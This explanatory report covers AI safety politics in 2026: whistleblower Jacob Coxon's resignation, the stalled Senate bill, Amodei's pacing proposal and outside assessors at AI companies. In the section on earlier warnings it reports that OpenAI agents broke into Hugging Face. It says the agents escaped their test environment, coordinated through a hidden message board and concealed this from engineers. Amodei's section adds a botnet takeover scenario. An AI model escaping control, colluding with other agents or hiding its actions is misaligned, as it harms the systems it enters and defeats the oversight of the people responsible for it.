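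Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes. It also lets an employee help without appearing as a source, by pointing the assessors to records they can check themselves. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI has less financial influence over Transluce than over its own staff. Transluce is not taking payment for the pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and had to approve the participants. Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI turned down. But it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI has yet to settle the details. An assessor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if nobody threatens it.

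The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit board will see more than the public does. It will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Toner said the 2023 board could not tell how well OpenAI's safety procedures worked because it depended on what Altman told it. The committee will have a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control, but the staff and investors who defeated the old board could still leave if they disliked the committee's decisions.

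## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the response in Congress

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned so that he could warn the public, while OpenAI's safety researchers were still finding out how much they could tell outsiders. His posts of 8 September 2026 reached far more people than earlier resignations from AI companies had, and several senior figures publicly agreed with him. Senators from both parties called for new rules within days, but their main bill had stalled by the end of the month.

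### What Coxon wrote and who agreed

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes much of his seven-post thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic understood the danger but believed it had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

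Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He had worked there for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Because he gave up those shares, he was probably not trying to raise Anthropic's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

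Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for extreme caution. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

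These replies were good evidence of what people inside the companies believed. If a senior colleague would publicly back a departing researcher 30% of the time when the fear he described was common at the company, and 3% of the time when he was exaggerating, one such reply would make the odds that the fear was common ten times higher. It would be much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because Coxon's colleagues had seen much of the same evidence and could be making the same mistake.

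### How the Senate bill stalled

Work on the main bill began before Coxon resigned. In late July John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). In early August the leading AI companies had also agreed at the White House to let the government review their most advanced models. That arrangement is voluntary, and officials kept the details private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

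Coxon's warning brought in lawmakers who rarely took part in debates about AI. By 11 September, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in every AI system. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

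Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI and had lost a Senate vote on it 99 to 1, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He now called the risk "scary as hell". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

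The draft bill would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing how the government could block the release of a dangerous model, with a role for the federal courts. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. These details come from *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the strength of the bill depended heavily on that definition.

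By 11 September the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Three days later President Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggested he would not sign it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. On 15 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

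The election gave lawmakers a reason to speak but little time to act, because the House of Representatives had only four working days left before polling day when Coxon resigned. Many Democrats described AI as a task for the new Congress in 2027. A senior Democrat on one House committee rejected the warning, telling Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

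### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

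That attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn much more from current models, so he believed even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

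His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary.

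The two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do, so better evidence of danger might not have led them to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause on 30 November, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that researchers probably needed many years to make superintelligence safe and that the US lead over China was nowhere near that long, so America should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

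### What had changed by December

Coxon also agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing scheduled for 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three of the companies accepted after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

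One of the council's proposals would pay whistleblowers a share of any fines authorities recover from AI companies. Dissenters could then profit from being right, somewhat as an arbitrageur does. But the payments would go to people who report violations, and Coxon objected to a race that broke no particular law.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | Connection with Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | Not law | Talks began before he resigned |
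| Government review of advanced models | Voluntary, agreed in August | Began before he resigned |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | At work | Amodei announced them four days after the resignation |
| Outside assessors inside OpenAI | Agreements announced in November | Altman promised access in the same week as Amodei |
| New York City whistleblower payments | Proposed before the October hearing | He agreed to testify at the hearing |

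The use of evaluators is the clearest change in company practice, but Coxon's resignation may not have caused it. Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and METR and Redwood Research had already examined OpenAI's records in August. The resignation may have led companies to make their commitments sooner or made those commitments harder to abandon.

According to Amodei, the White House also published an accord that advocated similar steps across the industry. In his November essay, he proposed going further with a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Voluntary limits are easier to drop than legal ones, especially if a competitor moves ahead.

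### Why earlier warnings had less effect

Lichtenberg compares Coxon with three people who had given similar warnings. Two of them were considerably more senior.

| Warning | Date | Views of the post | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google | May 2023 | He spoke to a newspaper | ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue |
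| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | The press was still covering the fight over Sam Altman's job |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | Public opinion was turning against data centres |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million within five days | The break-in was recent and an election was near |

Hinton had a Nobel Prize by 2026 and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so neither Coxon's standing nor a more frightening estimate explains the difference in reach.

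The break-in gave people a concrete example of what the warnings were about. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, described it in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). Hundreds of agents had worked together to escape their testing environment, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and then tried to hide what they had done from OpenAI's engineers. When Leike said in 2024 that OpenAI was neglecting safety, he had no comparable incident to point to.

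Voters had other reasons to be angry with the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who resents her electricity bill may welcome a warning about AI companies without having a view on extinction. That anger could explain some of the political response even if neither the evidence nor the number of people speaking out had changed.

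### Whether speaking together mattered more than new facts

The synchronization risk that traders face suggests another reason why Coxon got attention. Suppose a senator takes up an issue only if at least four prominent insiders raise it in the same week, because other news soon pushes it aside. Eight insiders who spoke three months apart would fail to move her, even if they had the same evidence and arguments as four who spoke in one week. An insider who spoke alone would also fail, even with a much better argument.

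Hubinger's reply may also have made it safer for his colleagues to speak, as each signature on the 2023 OpenAI staff letter made it safer for the next person to sign. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the Anthropic employees' replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had already made similar claims.

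This explanation does not easily account for the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had far more signatories, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet caused much less alarm. If numbers and seniority were enough, July should have been the turning point. But the letter made a modest request, and nobody had to give up a job to sign it. A resignation accompanied by a prediction of death is also easier to understand and repeat.

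A simpler explanation is that the facts had changed. Amodei said events over the summer had persuaded him, and Christiano's concern was about the very near term. People already knew about the break-in in July, but the detailed reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research came out only in late August. New facts could therefore explain a September response if the reports, rather than the break-in itself, alarmed people.

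A day-by-day record of what lawmakers said about AI would help separate the two explanations. If their concern rose sharply after the August reports and before 8 September, new facts would be the better explanation. If it hardly changed until Coxon's colleagues replied, synchronization would look more likely, although the publicity could have had the same effect. Dated risk estimates from company staff would also help. People who privately gave a 10% risk of extinction in 2025 but said so publicly only in September 2026 were probably waiting for others to speak, while those who raised their estimates after July were responding to evidence.

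Comparisons with other warnings would also be useful if they counted lawmakers who changed their position rather than laws passed. The heads of the leading AI companies jointly warned of extinction in 2023, before any incident like the break-in, and Congress passed no AI safety law in response. It had passed none after Coxon's resignation either, so the number of laws can't show which warning was more persuasive.

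The available evidence suggests that new facts did more than the colleagues' replies to change Amodei's mind, though the replies drew more public attention. He had supported preparations for a slowdown since July, weeks before Coxon resigned. Hubinger wrote about what "we really do earnestly believe", which sounds like a view people at Anthropic already shared.

### Publicity and self-interest

Sceptics can accept that the warning spread quickly without accepting that it was true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's 169 million views are no evidence that he understood the danger better than Sharma, whose post had about 1 million.

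The first burst of attention was also partly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Anyone who wants a warning heard might arrange this, but it means the speed of the early response was not a spontaneous sign of agreement.

Others suspected that such warnings served the companies. In a post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, had complained that big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. It may also gain from regulation if small competitors find the rules harder to meet.

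On 5 October Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's expected share offering. He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Anything that raised that valuation by even 1% would be worth about $20 billion to Anthropic's shareholders.

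Moreno thought the warnings were spreading panic, while critics of hype think the warnings attract investors. Rozen reported that AI shares fell worldwide on 14 September after industry leaders called for slower progress, which is weak evidence against the critics' view. The fall covers only one day, investors may have been reacting to the prospect of slower growth rather than to the danger, and Anthropic's shares were not yet trading.

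The policies a company supports are a better guide to its motives than its warnings. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. But he also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and a slowdown that binds every company would suit one already among the leaders.

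A more demanding test is whether Anthropic holds back when its competitors do not. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.
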